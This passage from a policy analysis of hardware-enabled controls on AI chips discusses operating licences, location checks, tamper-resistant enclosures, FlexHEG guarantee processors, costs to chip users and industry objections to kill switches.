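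Some blocks might also need longer-lasting licences than others. As insurance against a future attack on the cryptography, Petrie suggests adding blocks that store 10,000 secret bits and accept a licence only if it contains the right ones. Each licence reveals up to 50 of these bits, so frequent renewals would use them up. He therefore proposes monthly licences for these blocks.

### How long a licence should last

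Short licences give an authority more control, but they leave chips more exposed to failures of the issuing service. Suppose every chip has a licence of the same length, expiry times are spread evenly across that period, and each chip requests a new licence only when its old one runs out. If the service fails, the share of chips that stop is the length of the failure divided by the length of the licence.

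| Licence length | Chips stopped by a 12-hour failure | Longest a diverted chip can run after its last renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 1 day |
| 7 days | 7% | 7 days |
| 30 days | 1.7% | 30 days |

Losing even 1.7% of the chips in a 10,000-chip cluster, or about 170, may be enough to interrupt a training run that uses all of them. Operators would probably prefer permission to expire at the same time for all the chips in a cluster, and on different days for different clusters. A 12-hour failure would then stop only about one cluster in 60.

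The last column is also a best case, because the authority will keep renewing a diverted chip's licence until it learns of the diversion. If detection takes 90 days, the smuggler gets up to 120 days of use with 30-day licences and 91 with one-day licences. Halving the detection time would shorten that use by 45 days, more than the 29 days gained by switching from 30-day to one-day licences. Regular location checks may therefore do more to limit smuggling than very short licences.

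Renewing licences before they expire removes most of the outage risk without lengthening them. Suppose a chip with a one-day licence requests a top-up when 12 hours remain, and the authority restores the balance to 24 hours. Every chip then has at least 12 hours left when a failure begins, so a 12-hour failure stops none of them. An 18-hour failure would stop half the chips, compared with three-quarters if they renewed only at expiry. If chips topped up hourly, their balances would stay above 23 hours, and an 18-hour failure would stop none. In all these cases, a diverted chip could run for at most a day after its last renewal.

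The top-up has to fill the balance up to its limit instead of adding a full new licence. If a chip with 12 hours left receives another 24, it can run for 36 hours. Stored licences have the same effect, because a smuggler with ten unused one-day licences can run a chip for ten days.

Early renewal does not protect a chip that restarts during a failure, because both of Petrie's designs wipe the balance when the power goes off. Stored licences would let the chip start again, but a chip that needs to make a fresh request would have to wait. For network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or by hand. Neither form of delivery would help if the issuing service were down. The operator would then need another authority that could sign licences.

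### Introducing permission gradually

A regulator could begin by issuing licences automatically to every chip that requests one. This would show how often the licensing service fails and how many chips are in use, though it would not stop any smugglers. At first, chips could even keep running without a licence and only record when they would have stopped.

Owners would have good reason to object even to this mild first step. CNAS sees an advantage in putting the mechanisms on chips and leaving them unused, because governments could then respond quickly to a new threat. For foreign customers, that is a danger, because an authority could suddenly start refusing licences without touching the hardware. Nvidia's objection to kill switches therefore applies as soon as a chip carries the mechanism.

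The next condition could be location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips could deactivate or limit themselves if they move to an unauthorised area, and *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location to function. The authority could check a chip's location before signing each renewal of its operating licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that approvals could remain automatic in normal conditions, with refusals for chips that have moved to a prohibited country or are linked to a barred user.

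Inconclusive location checks would make it difficult to decide which chips to license. If an authority refused a licence to every chip it could not clearly locate, it would stop many chips that are where they should be. It could instead grant 30-day licences to chips that clearly pass and seven-day licences to those with inconclusive results while someone investigates, and refuse a licence only when there was stronger evidence of diversion.

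Conditions on use would be harder still. Petrie's 2025 paper raises the possibility of licences that allow only particular models or approved workloads, but leaves it to future research. Regulators could ask applicants to state their purpose, as his 2024 paper suggests, though a statement would not prove how the chips are used. Software can also classify what chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. An error rate of one in 20 is too high for deciding whose computers should stop, though it may be acceptable for choosing whom to audit.

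A regulator could also shorten licences as the service proved reliable, perhaps from 90 days to 30 and later to seven. Petrie's plan would improve the hardware over the same period, starting with firmware and introducing more secure chips two to four years later. The licence format would stay the same, so owners could keep the same application process. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that such a system can be effective without covering every old chip. If all new chips can take part, the share outside the system will fall over time.

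Which users the requirement should cover first depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to control large training runs, it makes sense to start with large clusters, as Aguirre's cluster threshold would. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, often with more than 100,000 H100s, and Petrie expects large companies to be able to handle the reporting. Smaller clusters could follow once renewals are routine. *The Closing Window* also proposes restricting small buyers' direct purchases and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep the number of smaller clusters down.

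Starting with large clusters would leave a gap in export controls, because smugglers often buy through shell companies and small resellers. An operator could also divide a large cluster on paper to stay below the threshold. CNAS would start with exports to places where diversion is likely, using firmware to link each chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence.

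## How tamper protection can be strengthened in steps

A firmware update can add a licence check to chips already in use, but an owner may be able to get round it by opening the server and altering the hardware. In January 2024, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* set out the first detailed plan for closing this gap in stages. Chip firms would first introduce firmware licences for high-risk exports, then make their chips tamper-evident, and inspectors would examine them occasionally. Later generations would have stronger defences, with the aim of "tamper-proofing" chips to reduce the need for inspections.

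### Matching protection to the opponent

CNAS considers three settings in which a mechanism might have to work: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In the first, the owner has little interest in defeating the mechanism, so ordinary firmware security is presumably enough. A covert adversary cheats only if nobody is likely to notice, so tamper evidence can deter it. Against an open adversary, who does not mind being caught, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can bypass its rules.

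Whether tampering would be covert or open also depends on the purpose of the rule. A company under domestic regulation would usually cheat covertly, because it has to hide the scheme from inspectors and potential whistleblowers on its staff. Such schemes can still be large, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. A state under a treaty that only verifies compliance would also act covertly, since it could leave the treaty if it did not mind exposure. But if the chips have to keep enforcing the treaty after a state leaves, the state could openly assign thousands of experts to tamper with them.

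By the same reasoning, a buyer of smuggled chips in China is an open adversary, who can take the hardware apart without hiding it because American inspectors cannot visit. Export controls may therefore need the strongest protection first, although CNAS's plan starts with the weakest.

| Protection | What it adds | Main opponent | Inspections | Chips already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware checks | Signed firmware that enforces rules or reports use | Companies that attack code | Few, if owners cooperate | Many can receive it |
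| Tamper-evident packaging | Seals, locks and cameras | Companies and states that fear exposure | Regular and random | Can receive it |
| Self-disabling enclosure | Sensors and a way to erase keys or destroy the chip | Well-funded groups, including smugglers | Fewer, mostly after alarms | Some could receive it |
| State-resistant hardware | Defences inside and around the chip, and a supervised supply chain | States | Mainly at factories | Cannot receive it in full |

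### Firmware checks on existing chips

A firmware update can add rules to processors already on the chip. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each of its AI chips, for tasks such as security and communication with the rest of the server. Two common features make the rules hard to remove. Secure boot lets a chip start only if the manufacturer has signed its firmware. Rollback protection makes the chip reject any firmware version below the minimum number stored in its protected memory, so an owner cannot reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

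These features suit cases where the likely opponent is a commercial firm. Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle handle the attacks such firms are likely to try. A regulator can do without routine inspections unless owners have a strong reason to tamper. In that case someone has to inspect the machines, because firmware cannot reliably detect changes to the hardware underneath it.

An owner might also refuse an update that repairs a flaw. CNAS proposes a dedicated security module that would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date. Current chips have some but not all of the necessary parts, so the complete module would probably require new hardware.

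Software on the server's ordinary processors can be introduced even faster. It can use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that signs a record of the programs loaded into it. A company could use the record to show which program trained a model. However, the company could still run a different program without these records, so this option helps with verification but not with permissioning.

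### Packaging that shows interference

Seals, locks and cameras would let inspectors see whether someone had opened a server. Nuclear inspectors have used such tools for decades, and most data centres already have cameras. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect early systems to rely heavily on these simple measures while engineers learn how reliable they are. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adapting them to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and could produce something usable within one to three years.

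Some Cold War seals were apparently possible to defeat, but random inspections can work even with imperfect seals. Let *f* be the share of chips that an operator has altered in a detectable way, and *n* the number of chips that inspectors pick at random. In a large cluster, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose an operator has altered 100 chips in a cluster of 10,000, or 1%. Inspectors who examine 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip if the seals reveal every alteration. If the seals reveal only half, the chance is still about 78%. Examining 300 chips would work just as well in a cluster of 100,000 with the same 1% altered.

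Random inspection fails when an attacker needs to alter only one chip, because inspectors who examine 300 of 10,000 chips have only a 3% chance of finding it. A thief who wants to steal a model may need to compromise just one machine, whereas an operator who wants to evade a licensing system may need thousands or millions of unlicensed chips. Random inspection is therefore much better for enforcing limits on large-scale computing than for protecting secrets.

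Operators could also alter chips and then claim to have lost them, so a regulator would have to limit unexplained losses. Inspectors must also be sure that the chips they examine are real, since the replica servers in the Super Micro case could have carried perfect seals. A chip that can sign a fresh challenge during the visit would be much harder to replace with a dummy.

### Enclosures that disable the chip

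A tamper-responsive enclosure detects a break-in and acts on it. Designers can surround the hardware with a fine electrical mesh whose properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. They can also add sensors for other kinds of interference. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

The right response to tampering depends on what the rule-maker wants to protect. Erasing the chip's secret keys is enough to prevent false reports, because the chip can no longer sign statements. But a smuggler needs only the computing power, so an enclosure that enforces operating licences has to make the chip unusable. It could send a damaging voltage through the chip, using a mechanism that engineers might be able to add to existing hardware. It could also permanently change thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches spread across the chip, but manufacturers would have to build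 these in from the start.

Owners would want assurance that nobody else could trigger the destruction. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the detection and response system separate from the processor that handles rules and updates, so that no one could set it off remotely. This answers part of the objection to kill switches, but a false alarm could still destroy a working chip.

Similar enclosures already protect small processors that store cryptographic keys. When *Technical Options* appeared in April 2025, four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few outsiders know how the defences work and nobody has publicly shown how well they would withstand an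 attack by a state.

AI chips are also much harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air, liquid or direct conduction has to carry that heat out of the enclosure without leaving an opening for tools. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design than one around each chip, and might fit existing data centres. But one break-in would expose every chip inside, and a sealed rack is awkward to repair.

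Inspectors would have less to do than with seals alone, because each enclosure could regularly send a signal that it had detected no tampering, and inspectors could concentrate on those that stopped sending it. For smuggled chips that inspectors cannot reach, the automatic response would be the only protection.

### Hardware meant to withstand a state

FlexHEG's designers think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they cannot estimate the cost per chip. O'Gara and colleagues likewise list protection against state-level attackers among the problems researchers still have to solve.

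The time and money needed to attack each chip matter because a state would have to repeat a physical attack many times. If a specialist team needs a week to free one chip from its enclosure, a hundred teams would need almost two years to free 10,000. Ansari considers attacks on thousands of individual chips economically implausible even for states. *Technical Options* is more cautious, since a state could make a successful attack routine. A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because the state could exploit it on every chip at once.

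States could also interfere before a chip reaches its owner. A weakness added during design or manufacturing would spread through a whole production run, which Ansari considers more dangerous than attacks on finished chips. To guard against this, countries could publish the design of the security parts and check randomly chosen chips against it. They could also buy three security processors from different manufacturers and have the system follow the majority if one disagrees. Most of the inspection would then take place at factories, and chips already made without such supervision could not be trusted as much.

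Petrie's embedded off-switches put defences throughout the chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per switch would be enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. But even if each switch were ten times as large, 10,000 of them would use only 5% of the transistors on an H100.

### FlexHEG and rules that can change

ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the 2025 reports on FlexHEG. FlexHEG's compliance processor, called the guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip inside the sealed enclosure.

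1. Data and instructions pass through hardware that the guarantee processor can read or control.
2. The guarantee processor records the work and recalculates a random sample to check the record.
3. It compares the record with the current rules.
4. It signs a certificate of the result, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without revealing how the developer trained it.
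5. If the rules require enforcement, it blocks work that breaks them.

The guarantee processor can be far slower than the AI chip because it only checks samples. The designers suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to check one of the chip's 192 main processing units. A small, simple processor is also easier for outsiders to examine, and its maker could publish the design without revealing the AI chip's secrets.

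The design can also avoid counting the same computation twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip added the other's total to its own, A would record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. FlexHEG's receipts list each chip's operations separately, so A can avoid adding its own 2,000 again. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

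Different changes to the rules could need different numbers of signatures. A new version of the whole system might need signatures from a large majority of the approved parties, while a new limit within an agreed range might need fewer. If the system is used only for verification, owners could choose whether to install an update, since each certificate shows which rules it covers. To enforce new rules, the authority can write a minimum version number into each operating licence, so that a chip with older rules stops when its current licence runs out. If licences last three months, owners can delay a change by up to that long.

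This gives some support to Aguirre's claim that oversight can become both more secure and more flexible, because the rules can change while the physical protection stays in place. To give owners some certainty, the designers consider a guaranteed minimum, such as a reduced speed that no later update could take away. However, if someone found a security flaw in the guaranteed part, the authorities could not fix it without the owners' cooperation.

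### Ways to build FlexHEG

The choice of hardware determines how soon FlexHEG could be available and how much the guarantee processor could observe. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares four hardware options.

| Option | What changes | Works with existing chips | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the server's ordinary processors | Yes, on suitable servers | Fast, but no figure |
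| Firmware | Code on processors in the chip or network card | Yes, with the manufacturer's help | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Added hardware | A new network card or plug-in device, plus an enclosure | Yes | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Integrated silicon | The AI chip or its circuit board | No | 3.7–7.9 years |

The designers prefer to start with the network card, which handles communication between servers. Data-centre operators can replace it without replacing the AI chip, and Amazon already uses its own cards for security. The card also has less data to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory and 900 with neighbouring chips, but only 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. However, much of the chip's activity never reaches the card. The card can compensate by reading the chip's memory, though a sophisticated attacker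 might be able to falsify those readings.

Integrating the guarantee processor into the AI chip's silicon would give it better data and make it harder to remove. The transition would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins serious work. That includes one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier AI development. It would take longer if companies bought new chips more slowly than they do now.

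An outside research group could develop much of the technology for $10 million to $100 million. The four main projects would take an estimated 40 to 90 person-years in total. But installing the technology in large data centres would require help from chip designers or data-centre operators, and the timing of this step is the least certain.

### Progress since the 2024 plan

CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to 4 years, which would be between July 2025 and January 2028 if counted from January 2024. The earlier date has passed, but the estimate assumed a serious effort by those firms, so the delay does not prove it wrong. Ansari allows another four years for new chips to spread, which would move the range to between mid-2029 and early 2032.

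That broadly agrees with the FlexHEG estimate for integrated silicon. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the FlexHEG reports, and Ansari takes the CNAS figures as given.

FlexHEG's designers wanted it to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Their estimate of two to four years for the faster options, counted from April 2025, gives a date between 2027 and 2029, so the target left almost no room for delay. They have a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. It could help to check claims about the chip's work, but it is far from a complete sealed system.

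Progress has been uneven, according to Ansari's ratings from April 2026. Inspections are ready now. Software location checks and attestation that builds on existing commercial security features are "near-term". FlexHEG, on-chip counters, off-switches and attestation that can withstand a state attacker still "require R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically is "speculative". The ratings come from one researcher's review of published work, so they could miss confidential projects at chip firms.

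Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence fits this pattern, since it provides attestation for newer chips but does not make them harder to open.

### Whether weaker protection is enough

Ansari argues that regulators should aim for tamper-evident chips rather than wait for tamper-proof ones. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors try to detect the misuse of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it. On this view, protection is good enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and if a state that tampers with its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors.

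This argument is convincing for data centres that inspectors can enter. If the operator needs thousands of altered chips, even mediocre seals create a serious risk of discovery, and other evidence, such as whistleblower reports, adds to it. But evidence of tampering is useless if nobody can collect it, and a smuggler's customer, unlike the countries where the IAEA works, has not agreed to inspections.

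Firmware licences would still make smuggled chips less attractive, so CNAS describes them as an additional precaution for exports already planned. They would be a poor reason to approve exports that officials would otherwise refuse, because a group that learned to defeat the firmware could sell the method to others.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the security features inside the chips may not deserve much trust. Researchers with physical access to devices have defeated current commercial protections. Some devices have become more secure, and iPhones, for example, are much harder to break into than they were a decade ago. However, security experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Better security can also slow a chip down or delay its release, so companies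 have a commercial reason to accept weaknesses.

Tamper protection would be harder under international agreements. China might have to trust security features designed in the United States, or the reverse, while each country controlled the buildings where its own chips ran. Cameras and seals can help detect tampering in those buildings, but they can't detect a weakness that the designer put into the chip.

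This limits Ansari's argument but does not refute it. Baker and colleagues also accept tamper evidence with random inspections as a minimum for the feature that keeps unauthorised firmware off a chip. But a seal only shows that someone has opened the hardware, and an operator who gets around the rules through a flaw in the code may leave every seal intact. Tamper-evident packaging is therefore sufficient only if the chip can already resist attacks that do not involve opening it.

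### The cost of a flaw in the hardware

Manufacturers can fix many firmware flaws with an update, but they usually cannot fix flaws in the circuits, or in code stored in permanent memory, after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues illustrate the possible cost of such a flaw by multiplying 4 million H100s by $30,000 each, which gives $120 billion. One study estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023 alone, and the worldwide count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten is about five times as large.

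The $120 billion is the price of replacing the chips, not a forecast of the actual cost. It excludes the cost of interrupted work, but it includes many chips that owners would eventually have replaced anyway. A regulator could avoid most of the expense by waiting for flawed chips to become obsolete, but the weakness would remain for years. This is a good reason to test a design on a small number of chips before requiring it on millions.

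Putting the security features in separate devices also reduces the cost. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which record samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. Engineers could design these devices mainly for security, install some versions around existing AI chips, and replace a faulty one without discarding the chip it monitors. FlexHEG's network card is closely related to the taps.

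Separate devices must infer what a chip is doing from the outside, so their results are less precise. Close monitoring might take one device per chip, or millions in total, while one sensor per server rack would be cheaper but could miss more undeclared work. The strongest network taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the AI chips. Baker and colleagues think the larger errors from separate devices would be most acceptable early in a verification regime. As developers learn to build capable AI systems with less computation, even a small undeclared share of a country's chips could matter.

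## What stronger requirements cost chip users

Location checks cost little. The firmware update would cost less than $1 million, and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. That is more than IAPS expected in 2024 for a more modest system, but even the highest figure is about 60 cents a year for each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If the network served only the 100,000 processors that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers, it would cost up to $125 a year for each. Companies would also have to pay for audits, legal work and responses to suspicious results.

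In the later stages, users lose mostly working time and independence. O'Gara and colleagues describe many of these losses without quantifying them, and their size depends on how often parts fail and how long approvals take.

### False alarms

In the first stage, a chip that wrongly fails a location check keeps running, but someone has to spend time explaining the result. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply may only mean that a chip is idle. If 0.1% of the chips in a cluster of 10,000 gave a suspicious result each day, the operator would have ten cases a day to explain.

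Users first risk downtime when chips need operating licences, because an authority that misreads a location check may refuse to renew a licence. Chips can also stop if the service that issues licences fails, although renewing early prevents most of this downtime.

False alarms cost more when enclosures disable the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a very low false-alarm rate per chip could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands. If each enclosure raised a false alarm once every 100 years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 100 a year, or two a week. If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the operator would lose $3 million a year, or 1% of the cluster's chip costs. Each loss could also interrupt a training run.

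### Repairs and rewiring

Firmware checks and licences don't seal the hardware, so technicians can work on it as before. Repairs get harder once inspectors rely on seals, because someone has to record why a seal was broken and fit a new one. A self-disabling enclosure keeps the owner's technicians out altogether, so the operator has to replace the whole sealed unit or wait for someone with permission to open it.

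O'Gara and colleagues also suggest pairing components, so that parts check each other's identities and work only in recognised combinations. This would hinder workshops that rebuild graphics cards for data centres, as some reportedly did in 2023. It would also stop an honest operator from reusing a working part from a broken machine unless the manufacturer approved the new combination.

Limits on connections between chips also burden users in the second stage. An operator who wants to enlarge a cluster has to ask for a higher cap, and if chips can connect only within a fixed set, broken ones are awkward to replace. Data centres also use many network layouts and mix equipment from different suppliers, so a limit designed for one data centre may not work in another. Smugglers could try to get round a limit by sending data through the server's ordinary processor. O'Gara and colleagues suggest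 slowing that connection as a deterrent, but honest users also need it, for example to load training data.

### Lost speed

A location check should barely affect a chip's performance. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, says the software would run separately from the chip's work, much as temperature monitoring does.

Encryption could be a larger burden because it runs all the time. The H100 already has dedicated circuits that encrypt data travelling between the chip and the server's processor. O'Gara and colleagues think the direct links to neighbouring chips, which carry about seven times as much data, would probably need such circuits too. This burden would begin with connection limits that rely on encryption and continue with any later design that checks data as it moves.

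O'Gara and colleagues do not measure the slowdown, and CSIS warns of added power use, heat and delay without measuring them. Even a small slowdown would matter. Slowing 10,000 chips by 1% is like losing 100 chips, or about $3 million of hardware. That is more than the lower estimate for running the worldwide location network for a year, although the hardware loss is spread over the several years the chips last.

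In theory, software could prove some facts about a model's training without new hardware. IFP, a think tank that supports FlexHEG, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

### Isolation and confidentiality

Operators of data centres without an internet connection face extra work from the first stage. CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act would let them use on-site audits or inventories, or a certification from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. Microsoft could use the certification, but a Malaysian firm would probably need the audits. In the second stage, staff can carry operating licences in by hand.

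Location checks don't have to reveal what a chip is computing. CAIS Action Fund argues that they are less intrusive than the data collection companies already do, which includes power readings that could show when a customer trains a model. However, Nvidia chose Fleet Intelligence to verify locations, and that tool also collects power readings, so a customer who enrols to prove where its chips are gives Nvidia those readings as well.

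Metered licences would add a record of how much work each chip does. FlexHEG's guarantee processor could read that work, although it is meant to release only a certificate. Companies worry about exposing trade secrets, and governments worry even more about exposing military projects. O'Gara and colleagues add that developers who fear leaks might race to stay ahead of rivals who could learn from the leaked information.

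However, stronger requirements could also improve confidentiality. IFP expects the same hardware to help protect models from theft, and an enclosure that keeps out smugglers' tools would also keep out a dishonest data centre employee.

### Resale and dependence

In the first stage, a seller might only have to report the chip's new owner. Once a chip needs an operating licence, its resale value depends on whether the authority will license the buyer. A chip with no prospect of a licence would be worth little more than its parts, and pairing could make the parts useless too. Regulators and owners also have different interests in how long a chip lasts. O'Gara and colleagues see an advantage in replacing AI chips after about three years, because attackers then have less time to find flaws, but an owner may be counting on selling the chip at that point.

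Foreign users depend on the United States even before their chips contain any new mechanism. A Commerce Department rule released on 16 November 2026 can require new authorisation for chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them to serve certain Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Owners who ignore the rule risk punishment but can keep using their chips, whereas operating licences would let the authority stop the chips from working.

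CSIS compares customers' likely reaction to chip controls with that of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet. These countries worry about American control through the jet's software, but also about rising costs. The comparison makes it plausible that chip controls would drive customers away, but it doesn't show how many would leave.

### One provider through all the stages

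A hypothetical Malaysian-owned cloud provider has 10,000 H100s in 200 racks. It replaces 500 faulty boards a year, each with one chip. It also wants to move a rack to another building, and one customer insists that the 500 chips it uses have no outside connection.

The provider already faces rules unrelated to the chips' own features. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, except to companies headquartered in the United States. The provider also needs authorisation to give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s, or 7.5% of this provider's chips. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

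| Requirement | Replace a board | Move a rack | Serve the isolated customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Report the old and new chips | Report the move and explain missing replies | Arrange audits |
| Operating licences | Get a licence for the new chip | Renew or load stored licences after the restart | Carry licences in by hand |
| Tamper-evident seals | Record the repair and reseal | Have the seals checked after the move | Admit inspectors |
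| Self-disabling enclosures | Replace the sealed unit or wait for an authorised technician | Keep the sensors powered on the road | Admit inspectors, because status signals cannot leave |
| State-resistant hardware | Use a replacement from a supervised factory | Keep the sensors powered on the road | Carry signed certificates out by hand |

If racks are unsealed and each board replacement takes a day, the provider loses 500 chip-days a year, about 0.01% of its capacity. If an enclosure surrounds each rack of 50 chips, and every repair shuts down the whole rack for a week while the provider waits for an authorised technician, the loss rises to 175,000 chip-days, or 4.8%. Opening each rack only once a year would reduce the loss only to about 4.4%, because dead chips would sit idle for six months on average. Enclosures around single chips would avoid most of this loss, but they are harder to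 build.

Moving the rack is easy in the first stage, since a move across Kuala Lumpur hardly affects a check designed to rule out China. If the chips need operating licences, all 50 could restart at once using stored ones. If the authority instead requires a successful location check at the new site, a week's delay would mean 350 lost chip-days.

A self-disabling enclosure needs power for its sensors during shipment. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying it the whole way, as carriers do for refrigerated goods. They also describe an enclosure that needs no battery. The chip derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure's material. Opening the enclosure changes these irregularities, so the chip can no longer recreate the key.

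Long licences would suit a customer that keeps its chips isolated from outside networks. Thirty-day numbered licences for 500 chips would fit on one storage device, and someone would bring in a new batch each month. Petrie's embedded off-switches would be much harder to accommodate. In his example, each chip needs 2,000 licences a day, so 500 chips would need a million. Staff would also have to carry the licence requests out as well as bring the licences in, and a customer that pays for isolation would probably refuse to allow this.

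### Whether the technology is ready

In a March 2026 statement, Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed "blanket mandates" for untested on-chip features (SIA 2026). He argued that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could weaken trust in American technology and hurt exports. TechNet, another industry association, wants technical experts to develop standards before Congress writes requirements into law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that methods for locating devices can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale.

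CAIS Action Fund replies that the industry cites the lack of deployment as evidence that the checks won't work, while itself opposing their deployment. It also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", which is consistent with what Representative Foster says the company told him in private.

It is now hard to defend calling location checks infeasible. It is fairer to call them untested, because the 100,000 enrolled processors show that customers can run the software, but not that it would catch a smuggler. The association's argument is stronger for new hardware. CSIS says major design changes usually take two to three years, far longer than the six months the bill would allow for its first requirement, though companies could meet that requirement with software or audits.

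Nvidia has also questioned the need for the checks. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant, according to Infobae. If so, even cheap checks might not be worthwhile. But Nvidia's claim covers only the cases that authorities and the press have found, and Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's computing power.

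### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company worries about hackers, and CSIS notes that any chip that regularly contacts an outside server gives attackers a new target. Critics often cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found weaknesses in it, and only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law.

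CAIS Action Fund answers that the Clipper chip let officials read private messages, whereas a location check reveals only a rough position. The bill also would not require kill switches, and the chip's owner could see and control the software. Nvidia itself has written that software features controlled by the user "are not hardware backdoors".

This is a good answer for location checks, although an owner who controls the software can switch the check off, so it is useful only if a missing reply has consequences. The answer doesn't apply to operating licences, which are a kill switch because their purpose is to let someone else stop the chip. Supporters of licences can still argue that several authorities should share the keys, or that some uses are dangerous enough to justify the risk.

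### China's questions

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited American experts' claims that the chips could be located or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips contained back doors.

The regulator had reason to ask, since American legislators had proposed location checks two months earlier. A denial from the manufacturer also proves little to a buyer who cannot inspect the circuits. IFP proposes publishing the security design so that independent researchers can look for hidden access. Nvidia has taken a small step in this direction by publishing the code that Fleet Intelligence customers install, but that code does not show what the chip's firmware can do.

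Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so its questions are weak evidence of how other customers would react. Nvidia has few data-centre chip sales left to lose in China, where its revenue from them was close to zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Mistrust would hurt sales more in countries such as Malaysia.

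### Surveillance and the comparison with medicines

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese agreement on AI, against some critics' claim that tracking AI chips would create a "global panopticon". Alexander compares the plan's rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and admit inspectors, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult, but most people hardly notice these rules. An AI chip such as the H100 costs about $40,000, so Plan A's rules would not cover ordinary phones and laptops.

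Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 3% increase in about a month. He also guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. A chip expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th percentile, so these are rough impressions.

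He concedes that controlled medicines are a nuisance. Doctors fill out more forms, patients miss prescriptions because of errors, and shortages occur. A cloud provider waiting for a licence would face similar problems. He also accepts that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a real loss of freedom.

The comparison with drug regulation works well against the claim that chip rules would put everyone under surveillance. It works less well for Plan A's last step, which would let either the United States or China halt work in a data centre at any time. No drug regulator, domestic or foreign, can make pills stop working after a pharmacy has sold them. O'Gara and colleagues worry more than Alexander about concentrated power, because an agency that could see and stop many companies' work would attract hackers even if it never abused its position.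 They suggest monitoring only the highest-risk hardware.

### When security and flexibility conflict

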